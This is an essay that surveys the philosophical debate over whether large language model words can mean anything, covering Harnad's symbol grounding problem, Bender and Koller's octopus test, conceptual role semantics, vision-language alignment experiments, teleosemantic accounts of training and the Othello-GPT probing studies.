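# The symbol grounding problem and large language models: can their words mean anything?

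## Harnad's problem, his solution, and whether it applies to neural networks

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a machine can mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who read them. The marks in a railway timetable stand for towns and trains because readers take them that way, but a person's thought about a train seems to be about a train whether or not anybody else interprets it. *Reference* is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. *Intrinsic meaning* is meaning that a system's words or states have without an outside interpreter, and *grounding* is whatever connects symbols to something other than more symbols.

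The cognitive psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was arguing against the view that thinking is only symbol manipulation of the kind a computer program performs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the question because they learn language mostly or entirely from text. People who think a model's words can mean something have looked for the source of that meaning in the relations among words, in the causal history that ties texts to what they describe, and in perception and action.

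### Symbol systems and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad defines a symbol system by eight conditions. Three are about its tokens: they are arbitrary and physical (scratches on paper, holes in a tape, events in a computer), some are simple, and others are strings of simple ones. Four are about the rules for manipulating the tokens: the rules are explicit, are themselves strings of tokens, combine and recombine tokens, and depend only on the tokens' shapes, not their meanings. The remaining condition is that the whole system, including its parts and rules, can be systematically interpreted as meaning something.

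Suppose a program stores "Ann is the mother of Bob" and "Bob is the father of Cleo" and has a rule for deriving "Ann is the grandmother of Cleo". If you consistently replaced each word with a random string, the program would run exactly as before. A thermostat, by contrast, is not a symbol system. It can be described as obeying the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but nobody has written that rule inside it, and it has no parts that could recombine into a different rule. Harnad insisted that a symbol system meet all eight conditions, which matters for whether his problem applies to neural networks.

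Harnad began his criticism of symbol systems as models of the mind with the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines receiving strings of Chinese characters and following instructions that tell him which characters to send back based on the shapes of those he received. His replies pass for a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer running the same program would do, but he understands none of the Chinese. So the computer does not understand it either, or at least not by virtue of running the program. The best-known reply is that Searle is only one component of a system that might understand Chinese as a whole, even if he does not. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) wrote that he and Harnad agree on the force of the argument and on little else.

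Harnad's own example uses a Chinese/Chinese dictionary and doesn't depend on deciding who understands what in the Chinese room. Suppose you have to learn Chinese as a second language with only this dictionary. Looking up one string of characters leads you only to other strings, not to what any of them means. Harnad called this difficult but not hopeless, since cryptologists do decipher ancient languages. He thought they could do so because they already have a first language and knowledge of the world. But he considered it impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, and a machine that has only symbols is in that position.

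In a 1990 footnote to this passage, Harnad wrote that the task would be just as impossible if the dictionary were replaced by the entire body of Chinese literature, plus all its computer programs and anything else that symbols can encode. This is close to the data on which companies train language models. But he gave no separate argument for the claim. Literature contains much that a dictionary lacks, such as which words occur together and what people say follows from what, so one may doubt that the task would be just as impossible.

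*Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (Harnad, 1993) partly answers that doubt. Harnad argued that even if a large enough body of text left only one way of matching its words to the world, and someone could prove this, the grounding problem would remain, because an outside reader would still be making the match. The strength of this reply depends on whether meaning requires more than a determinate place in a structure. Some defenders of language models deny that it does.

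### From horses and stripes to zebras

The usual response in 1990 was that a symbol system gets its meaning once somebody connects it to the world "in the right way", for example through cameras and sensors. Harnad thought that the phrase "in the right way" left nearly all of the problem unexplained. He held that picking out the things symbols refer to is most of what cognition does, and he proposed to build this ability from the bottom up.

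The lowest level consists of *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects project onto the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. A system can lay one icon over another to judge whether two things look the same and how much they differ. Harnad called this ability discrimination. It is not enough to identify what an object is, because there are too many icons, they blend into one another, and they do not mark which features separate horses from donkeys.

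For that, the system needs *categorical representations*, which are icons reduced to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. Evolution may supply some of these filters, but a creature has to learn most of them. Harnad proposed neural networks for this task because they are good at learning patterns from examples. In 1993 he illustrated the learning with a world of mushrooms, where some are edible and others look very similar but make you sick. The network adjusts to the consequences of its mistakes until it sorts the mushrooms well enough to keep the creature fed. If the creature moves to new territory where the old features mislead, the network has to revise them.

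Once a system can sort horses from everything else, it can attach an arbitrary name, "horse", to the category. Harnad did not count the name as meaningful yet. It is a label that comes out in the presence of horses, and a list of such labels is an inert taxonomy. Meaning in the full sense requires that names combine into propositions, and his example of how they do so is the best-known part of the paper:

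"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the words that define it. Harnad claimed only that some set of words must be at the bottom of the hierarchy, not that "horse" and "stripes" are among them. Descriptions can then ground the rest of the vocabulary, including words for things that nobody could ever perceive. His later example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. We understand the phrase because we understand "horse", "horn" and "vanish".

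An old objection to Harnad's categorical step is that the features it requires do not exist. Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to have no property in common, and some psychologists concluded the same about horses. Harnad answered that people sort horses reliably, so their senses must be picking up something, and that introspection was the wrong way to find it. Neural networks later learned to recognise objects in photographs, which supports his view that a machine can learn such categories. Their success does not settle how to ground "justice" or "game", which he expected to do through chains of description.

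In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object to the whole scheme. They argue that tying the word "horse" to a sensory representation ties one representation to another, and leaves open how the sensory representation comes to be about horses. This is not quite fair to Harnad, who said that the link from object to icon is purely causal and that an icon by itself no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. But there is still a gap, because a horse and the light bouncing off it both cause the pattern on the retina, and causation alone does not determine which of them the internal state is about. To close this gap, Harnad looked at what the whole system can do.

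Harnad therefore set two tests. A system passes the formal test if it meets the eight conditions, and the behavioural test if it can distinguish everything its symbols refer to from other things, name it and describe it. If the system passes both, its interactions with the world determine what its symbols mean, and the meaning no longer depends on an interpreter.

Harnad considered grounding a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols produce a useful automatic dictionary, he saw no reason to demand that they mean anything to the machine, though he thought grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. He also acknowledged that passing both tests does not guarantee subjective meaning, but thought it was as close as anyone could hope to get. In 1993 he went further and allowed that it was logically possible for a grounded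 system to lack intrinsic meaning and for an ungrounded one to have it. He gave reasons for thinking that a robot with the full range of human abilities would have a mind, but did not claim to have proved it.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) briefly describes how it handles text. Software first cuts the text into pieces, which may be whole words or parts of words, and assigns each piece a vector, a long list of numbers. As the vectors pass through the layers, a mechanism called attention updates each one with information from the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" comes to reflect that "it" refers to the class. The network then gives a probability for every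 possible next piece. After "To be or not to", it should give "be" most of the probability.

The weights start out useless, and training sets them. In pre-training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the piece of text that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right piece more probable. It repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless replies.

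### Whether vectors escape the problem

In a 1990 table comparing neural networks with symbol systems, Harnad listed freedom from the grounding problem as a strength of networks, "as long as" they were not meant to be symbol systems. His reason came from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that networks lack parts that combine and recombine according to a syntax. Symbol systems explain why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", but networks offered no obvious explanation. These networks therefore avoided the grounding problem by lacking properties that Harnad thought language requires.

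By 1993, Harnad had described a case much closer to a language model. If a network's inputs and outputs are both symbols, and the network is simulated on an ordinary computer, then it is probably a symbol system after all, and an ungrounded one. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT. He wrote that the symbols of vector algebra also have arbitrary shapes, and that a computer can multiply vectors without understanding what they stand for.

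That is true, but it proves less than it may seem to. The numerals in the computation stand for numbers, but the dispute is about whether a whole vector stands for, say, dogs. And if running on a digital computer were enough to make a network symbolic, Harnad's 1990 exemption would cover almost no network that anyone has built. He warned in the same paper against confusing what a network can do with the medium that simulates it. His point about inputs and outputs is stronger.

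Recent work also bears on whether networks really lack recombinable parts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to rebuild the vectors of seven language models out of explicit symbolic structures. They treat a sentence as a set of fillers (the words) in roles (subject, verb, object), give each filler a vector f and each role a vector r, and compute

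W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where ⊗ multiplies the two vectors into a table of numbers, Σ adds up the tables for all the pairs, and W and b reshape the sum into a single vector. When they put these constructed vectors in place of a network's own, its behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit a sentence from the inside. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" to the object's role, and the network went on as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

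Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reach the opposite conclusion about networks in general. They tested a model that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained specifically to combine familiar elements in new ways, and found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its training data. Both results can be right, because they concern different networks, and a network may build its representations from recombinable parts and still fail to apply a rule as widely as Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

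The grounding problem applies to these models whichever side of that dispute is right. If McCoy and colleagues are right, Harnad's original reason for exempting networks does not hold for these models. If they are wrong, the dictionary argument still applies, because it depends on what the learner has to work with, not how the learner is built. The person with only a Chinese dictionary has a brain, which is a kind of neural network, and still cannot work out what the words mean. In *Grounding Analog Computers*, a commentary on Harnad, the computer scientist Bruce MacLennan made the related point that people attach meanings to the variables of machines that compute with continuous quantities, just as they do to the symbols of a digital computer.

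Vectors do differ from classical symbols in one way. The shape of the word "dog" has nothing to do with dogs or with the shape of "puppy", while a model's vectors for the two words lie close together because people use the words in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore say that the vectors are not arbitrary. But a pattern in language shapes them. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater had made much the same point about the networks of the early 1990s, in a passage that Harnad quoted with approval. They said the networks' internal states were non-arbitrary only in relation to the inputs, not to the things the inputs represented.

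Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly restate the problem for vectors. In a post for the Brains Blog, they ask whether a model trained only on text has vectors that are ever about "dogs, uranium, elections, or rainstorms", or only about patterns in language. They call whatever makes a representation about a thing in the world *referential grounding*, and they believe that language models can have it. They treat whether a model understands anything or has a mind as a separate question. Harnad, by contrast, asked in 2023 what it would take for words to mean something *to* the model. He had written of "intrinsic" meaning throughout the 1990 paper, but now remarked that he did not really know what the phrase meant.

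## Meaning from the relations between words: the octopus test and conceptual role

A language model learns how words go together. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system can never learn from this what words mean. Much of the later debate about language models responds to their paper, especially to its story about an octopus.

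### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller use *form* for whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of *communicative intentions*, what speakers mean to get across. M contains the pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use e to convey i, and understanding means getting from e to i. Conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context, helps a listener do this but isn't enough on its own. For example, when a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you have to work out that she wants your hand inside your coat.

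Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Such a system sees the expression e in each pair but never the intent i, so they conclude that it cannot learn the relation between the two. More text would not help, because it would only supply more expressions. This inference is open to doubt, since people often work out what they cannot observe from what they can. Bender and Koller use the octopus story to argue that nobody could do so from text alone.

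Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are, but it may have noticed that the words appear in the same places as "mango" and "nail". It sends what B used to send in reply to such messages, "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well accept this. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, so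 A would realize that she was not talking to B, if she survived.

The story contains a prediction and a claim about meaning, which are easy to confuse. The prediction is that a system that learns only from text will fail once the conversation turns to new practical problems. The claim about meaning is that the octopus's words mean nothing, even when A is fooled, because A does all the interpreting. That claim could still be true if the octopus had given perfect advice about the bear.

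The prediction has not held up. When Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often give plausible answers to such requests, and they expect a superintelligent octopus to do better still. Language models also reply sensibly to sentences that nobody has written before, so they do not need a stored reply for each. This counts against Bender and Koller's argument that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say.

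Today's chatbots are not a clean test of the octopus argument, because developers train many of them on images as well as text, and Bender and Koller exempted systems that learn from more than form. But *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained only on text have also done well at tasks that researchers once considered visual, including answering questions about pictures and controlling robots. The octopus still could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

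None of this affects the claim about meaning. If meaning is a relation to intentions outside the text, then good replies are at most indirect evidence of it. Bender and Koller acknowledged, for example, that some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, and that if these became as accurate as other translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. Their argument therefore depends on their account of meaning, and critics have mostly attacked that account.

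### Conceptual role

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, but do not show, that words need a connection to objects. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022), they argue that reference is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. People understand "justice" and "wit", though there is no object to point to. They also understand "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", though the first does not exist and the second could not. Reference is not sufficient, they argue, because "morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people used the two terms for a long time without knowing that.

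Their most developed example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture one, but a stamp could be made of glass, too small to see or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. You know what "postage stamp" means without having considered all these possibilities. In each case, somebody pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that somebody else will deliver it. When credit cards were introduced, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

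Piantadosi and Hill conclude that meaning comes mainly from *conceptual role*, the pattern of relations that a concept has to others in the same system. They compare it to the equation f = m·a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining them. Most people find the equation meaningful even though they can say little about what its terms ultimately refer to.

The examples are weaker objections to Bender and Koller than they may seem. Bender and Koller did not say that every meaningful word refers to an object, and they allowed intentions about bank accounts and purely hypothetical worlds. "Aphid-sized accordion" has no referent, but "aphid" and "accordion" do, so Harnad could explain the phrase through its grounded words, as he explained "unicorn". Sceptics think a language model has a stranger kind of vocabulary, in which *no* word refers to anything. Piantadosi and Hill do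 not claim that human language is like this. They treat reference as one optional aspect of conceptual role, which matters for some concepts and not for others.

Their view does change what would count as evidence. If meaning is conceptual role, we have to look at how a model's internal states relate to one another. Nobody can rule out meaning by pointing to the model's training data, its architecture or the fact that it learned by predicting words. A model that treats stamps as things people attach to letters for delivery has part of the concept of a stamp. Likewise, the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut, which leaves out what coconuts look like. The word "water" meant something to people before they knew water was H₂O, even though their concept of it was incomplete.

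Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a learner might get beyond the expressions it observes. Human concepts shaped the text, so a learner might infer them from it, as physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a 1980 result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many variables from a record of only one. In principle, this answers the argument that a learner with one side of a relation can never work out the other, but experiments are needed to determine whether text contains enough information.

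### Matching words to colours and captions to photos

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this with 367 colour names and their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows. They gave GPT-3, then a leading text-only model, a prompt listing the codes and names of six basic colours and 57 shades from one region of the colour space, such as the reds. The prompt ended with the code of a colour from outside that region, such as navy blue, for GPT-3 to name.

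GPT-3's first answer was right 23% of the time. Four smaller models were right between 6% and 11% of the time, and random choice among the names scored about zero. The marking was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". But even GPT-3's wrong answers tended to be close to the right one, such as "wine" for "dark red".

Web pages contain many tables of colour codes, so GPT-3 might have memorised some. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the colour space, so that "red" went with the code of another colour but all the distances between colours stayed the same. Accuracy hardly changed, at 21%, but it fell to 11% when they assigned the names at random. GPT-3 was apparently using the relations among colours that it had learned from text, though it needed the examples to determine how the colour space was oriented.

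Later experiments used no examples. Bender and Koller had imagined a similar case in 2020. Suppose you train a system on English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing to connect the two, and then ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They thought the task impossible, because the form of English sentences contains no information about what a speaker might be referring to outside language.

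Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried a small version of this in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. They measured how similar a vision model's vectors for ten kinds of object were to one another, and did the same for a language model's vectors for the ten names. Then they searched the 3.6 million possible ways to pair the ten objects with the ten names for the one that made the two sets of similarities agree best. With the best vision model, this matched up to 80% of the names correctly on one set of images and all of them on another, compared with 10% for guessing.

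The strongest result so far comes from Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*. They used vision models trained without captions and text models trained without images. They ran the vision models on about 41,000 photos of everyday scenes and the text models on about 41,000 captions, none of which belonged to any of those photos. They pooled the vectors from all the vision models into one space, and those from all the text models into another. They then looked for the rotation R and the pairing π of photos with captions that maximise

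Σᵢ (R xᵢ) · y_π(i)

where xᵢ is the vector of photo i and y_π(i) is the vector of the caption paired with it. The sum is large when paired vectors point in the same direction. The search starts from a rough match between clusters of photos and clusters of captions. It then alternates between finding the best pairing for the current rotation and the best rotation for the current pairing.

Yin and colleagues tested the rotation on new photos whose true captions they knew. On average, only 1% of the captions ranked above the true one, compared with 50% expected by chance. A rotation fitted using true pairs reduced this to 0.4%. The method also named what was in pictures from ten other collections with an average accuracy of 19.6%, compared with 24.7% when true pairs were used. The method of Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, failed in 68 of 105 runs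 when it matched one vision model to one text model at a time, while the pooled version never failed.

If sentences contained no information about what they refer to, nobody could have matched captions to photos like this. So Bender and Koller were wrong on that point, although ranking captions is much easier than counting jumping dogs. The text was also unusually helpful, since people had written it to describe scenes like those in the photos. But the matching still worked when Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues took photos from one collection and captions from another. The average share of captions ranked above the true one rose from 15% to 24%, which is still much better than chance.

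A concept's role also includes its effects, which Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested more directly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's internal space that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Using 1,446 words that did not include "dog" or "elephant", they fitted a rotation to map a text-only model's directions onto those of a model that handles images. They rotated the text-only model's direction from "dog" to "elephant" and added it to the image model's processing of one half of a picture with a dog in each half. The image model then reported an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. Across 24 such swaps and four source models, three of them text-only, this worked in 92% of tests. However, the image model had learned from pictures paired with text. In image classifiers that had never processed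 text, the rotated direction had only about a fifth of the effect of the classifier's own direction for the word.

Researchers dispute how far text and vision models agree. Koepke and colleagues took the ten nearest neighbours of an item in a vision model's space and in a language model's space, and counted how many were the same. About 13.5% matched in a collection of 1,024 image–text pairs, compared with 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose for a vision model, but captions about the same make of car for a language model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and vision share broad categories but not fine detail. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives more support to shared detail, since agreement about near neighbours remained after it corrected for model size. But Koepke and colleagues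 answer that in a collection of about a thousand items, even the nearest neighbours often share only a broad category. Yin and colleagues' result also fits their conclusion, since a correct caption 1% of the way down a list of some 40,000 still has about 400 wrong ones ahead of it.

### Whether structure can fix reference

These experiments support the view that text carries much of the world's structure. They don't establish Piantadosi and Hill's stronger claim that having the right relationships between concepts allows you to determine what those concepts refer to.

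Suppose a model's vectors for four colour words are equally spaced around a circle, and there are four equally spaced hues to match them with. There are 24 possible pairings. A pairing that preserves every distance can match "red" with any of the four hues, and the next word around the circle with either of that hue's two neighbours. Those two choices fix the other two matches. So 4 × 2 = 8 pairings preserve every distance, and the structure alone doesn't determine which of them is correct.

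Uneven spacing reduces the number of pairings that preserve every distance. If the gaps around both circles are 60, 120, 60 and 120 degrees, four pairings do so. If they are 50, 80, 110 and 120 degrees, all six distances between the words are different, and only the true pairing works. Real vocabularies are large and irregular, so exact symmetry is probably not the main obstacle, though Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers list it among the limits of their method.

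More seriously, the best structural match may be the wrong one. When Yin and colleagues tried their method on medical scans with their captions, and on molecules with their descriptions, it did no better than chance. A better search would not have helped, because the wrong matches scored higher than the ones fitted with true pairs. A defender of conceptual role can reply that these models had not learned the relevant structure well enough. That may be right, but then we cannot assume that the best fit is the true one.

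Even a unique and correct match doesn't explain why the colour words are about hues. Four towns around a lake could have the same gaps between them as the four unevenly spaced colour words, so the words would match the towns too. Patel and Pavlick's rotated colours raise the same problem. The relations among the colour words fitted the true codes and the rotated ones about equally well, and GPT-3 needed the examples to identify which set was in use.

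In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz objects to a proposal by the computer scientist Anders Søgaard that a system could connect words to their referents by learning a map from a language model's vectors to a vision model's. Eichholtz argues that a resemblance between two structures is neither necessary nor sufficient for one to refer to the other. Identical twins resemble each other, but neither is about the other. Eichholtz also argues that the vectors lack the right historical relations to things, and that the methods for finding the map bring in meaning from outside, which Eichholtz calls "semantic contamination".

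The experiments without paired examples weaken the charge of contamination, at least if the charge is that researchers tell the system which words go with which images. They do not resolve the point about resemblance. And because the researchers fitted the map, Harnad could repeat his 1993 reply that an outside reader is making the connection.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that conceptual role is enough only for words such as "and". If you infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of them from "A and B", you know all there is to know about what "and" means. Unlike "and", "horse" refers to something. If the same sentences were true of some other animal on a distant planet, the inhabitants could make all our inferences with the word "horse" and still be talking about that animal instead of horses.

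A defender of conceptual role could plausibly deny that reference matters for "wit", but not for "bear". When A asks for help, she needs advice about the animal behind her, and if "bear" referred to nothing, no sentence using the word could be true or false of that animal.

A more promising reply is that a language contains far more than four colour words. "Red" is also related to blood, ripe tomatoes and traffic lights, and towns around a lake do not fit all of those relations. Each further relation rules out rival interpretations. But with enough ingenuity one can always find some odd set of relations among other things that fits equally well, so the defender has to say which relations count, and why.

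The best answer is that a concept's role can include its connections to perception, to action and to the things it refers to, as well as to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill leave this open when they call reference an aspect of conceptual role. On this view, the relations between words narrow down what "horse" could refer to, and may rule out most of the alternatives. But the connection between the word and horses is not a relation between words, so a text-only model would have to get it from somewhere else.

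## Meaning through causal chains and training history

Most people have never seen uranium, but they can still talk about it. They learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to chemists who had the metal in front of them. A language model's training text comes from people in the same chain. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this connection, together with the right kind of training, can make a model's vectors be about things in the world. They posted the paper in April 2023, revised it in 2025 and published it in February 2026.

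### Information and selection

Researchers use "grounding" for at least five things, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate:

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to what it is about, as "Paris" refers to the city.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word to sensory and motor representations, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick.
- *Relational grounding* connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
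- *Communicative grounding* is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects a word to stored facts, such as those in a medical database.

They keep only referential grounding because the other kinds connect representations to one another or assume that some of them already have meaning. They reject Harnad's scheme for the same reason.

Their explanation of referential grounding comes from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function. A state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying it. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. But every effect carries information about its cause, so if information were enough for representation, representation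 would be trivially common.

If an internal state represented whatever causes it, it could never be in error. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when an edge is in view. They may also fire at Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see the sides of a triangle that nobody drew. If the cells represented whatever makes them fire, they would represent "an edge or a drawing like Kanizsa's", and their firing at the drawing would not be an error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces this difficulty, called the disjunction problem, to the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

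Selection can explain why the cells' response is a mistake. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Similarly, animals have these cells because responding to edges helped earlier animals find their way around and feed themselves. Firing at Kanizsa's triangle is a mistake because the cells are then failing to do what evolution selected them for.

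### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the information condition. People write about what they see and do, so text carries information about the world, and a model's states can carry it too. The experiments that matched captions to photos support this. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their post for the Brains Blog that a model differs substantially from an animal because it depends completely on such indirect links.

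The selection condition is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards a model only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that training can nevertheless select states for tracking the world.

The argument from post-training uses a toy case of a model that follows instructions but has not been trained to be accurate. Judges compare pairs of its answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. One of the model's internal states might carry information about which cities are capitals. If that state helps to produce the answers that judges prefer, training will preserve or strengthen it. The state then has the function of tracking capitals, and if it leads the model to call Sydney the capital of Australia, it has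 misrepresented something. The model does not have to be reliable for the state to have this function.

However, judges can only compare an answer with what they believe. If they all share a misconception, training will favour states that match it. Raters also reward things other than truth. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, note that non-expert raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a user's mistake to one that corrects it. The disjunction problem therefore returns, because the state's function could be to track capitals or to track what people believe about capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided when a theory of representation is meant to explain how a system behaves. That view is reasonable for cells in the visual cortex but less satisfying here, because the original question was whether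 a model's states are about the world or only about what people say.

Their more tentative argument, from pre-training, is about efficiency. There are far more possible descriptions than situations. A network could memorise the descriptions, but it needs fewer parameters if it represents the situations behind them. Pre-training should therefore favour internal states that track whatever produced the text.

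### Othello-GPT

The best evidence for this comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To know which moves are legal, you have to know the colour of every disc, which may have changed many times.

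Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, and the network had no information about the rules or about which squares were neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

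They then trained a *probe*, a second small network that tries to work out from Othello-GPT's vectors whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, it was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. But a probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also edited the vectors. To change the colour of one disc, they repeatedly adjusted a vector x:

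x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board the probe decodes, B′ is the board the researchers wanted, L measures the difference between the two, and α sets the size of each step. They edited several layers in turn, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the old board. The edits changed the network's predicted moves in line with the new board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Once they looked for "mine" and "yours", they could read the board with a much simpler probe and change a disc's owner by adding a vector. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the network first updates its board and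 then uses it to find the legal moves. It also reports that even single-layer networks develop a representation of the board.

So predicting text can teach a network more than which tokens tend to follow which. But Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this argument to work only in limited domains, since a game has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules, while most text does not. Othello also differs from most text because the list of moves completely determines the position, which a simple program can calculate. A computer generated most of these games, so nobody played them on a board. By contrast, what people write about uranium does not determine what uranium is like, and where they are wrong, pre-training favours the states that predict their mistakes. Othello-GPT therefore provides little evidence about whether pre-training can produce states whose function is to track things that text can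 describe wrongly.

The experiment that replaced "dog" with "elephant" inside a model shows that a model's states affect what it does, but not whether training selected those states for tracking dogs or for tracking talk about dogs.

### Objections to the account

If someone filled an untrained network with random numbers that happened to match a fully trained model's weights exactly, the two would behave identically. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the accidental network's states would still be about nothing, because they have no causal links to the world and no training selected them. Even a brief period of fine-tuning would begin to give them content. A network that reached the same weights through pre-training alone would have only the grounding that pre-training can provide.

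The example is a version of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that Nicholas Shea, a leading defender of this kind of theory, likewise accepts that Swampman would at first lack settled content. This is a real drawback of the account, because you couldn't learn whether a model's words referred to anything by testing and inspecting it unless you also knew where its weights came from. But history matters to other things in this way too. For example, even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of where it came from.

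The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects to the argument from post-training. He says fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure" that does not explain why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their words mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters. Simple animals have states that are about the world, and a complex machine might produce impressive output without having any such states. In their 2026 post, they note that fine-tuning has become much more important to what models can do.

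This answers Grindrod, but *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) raises a harder version of the objection. Models not trained on human feedback also write text that seems meaningful. If fine-tuning supplied the meaning, the same sentence could be meaningful when a fine-tuned model wrote it and meaningless when the original model did. Coelho Mollo and Millière can appeal to pre-training, but only in the limited domains where they think that argument works.

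In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026), a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, attacks the use of teleosemantics itself. Cojocariu points out that the theory gained its credibility from animals such as frogs. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so the world selects frogs that can detect flies, whereas training selects a language model for producing suitable text. Human raters know what fire is, but the model receives only a score for a piece of writing. Cojocariu also distinguishes "causal ancestry" from "causal coupling". A frog's fly detector stops firing when the fly leaves, while a model's states respond to text.

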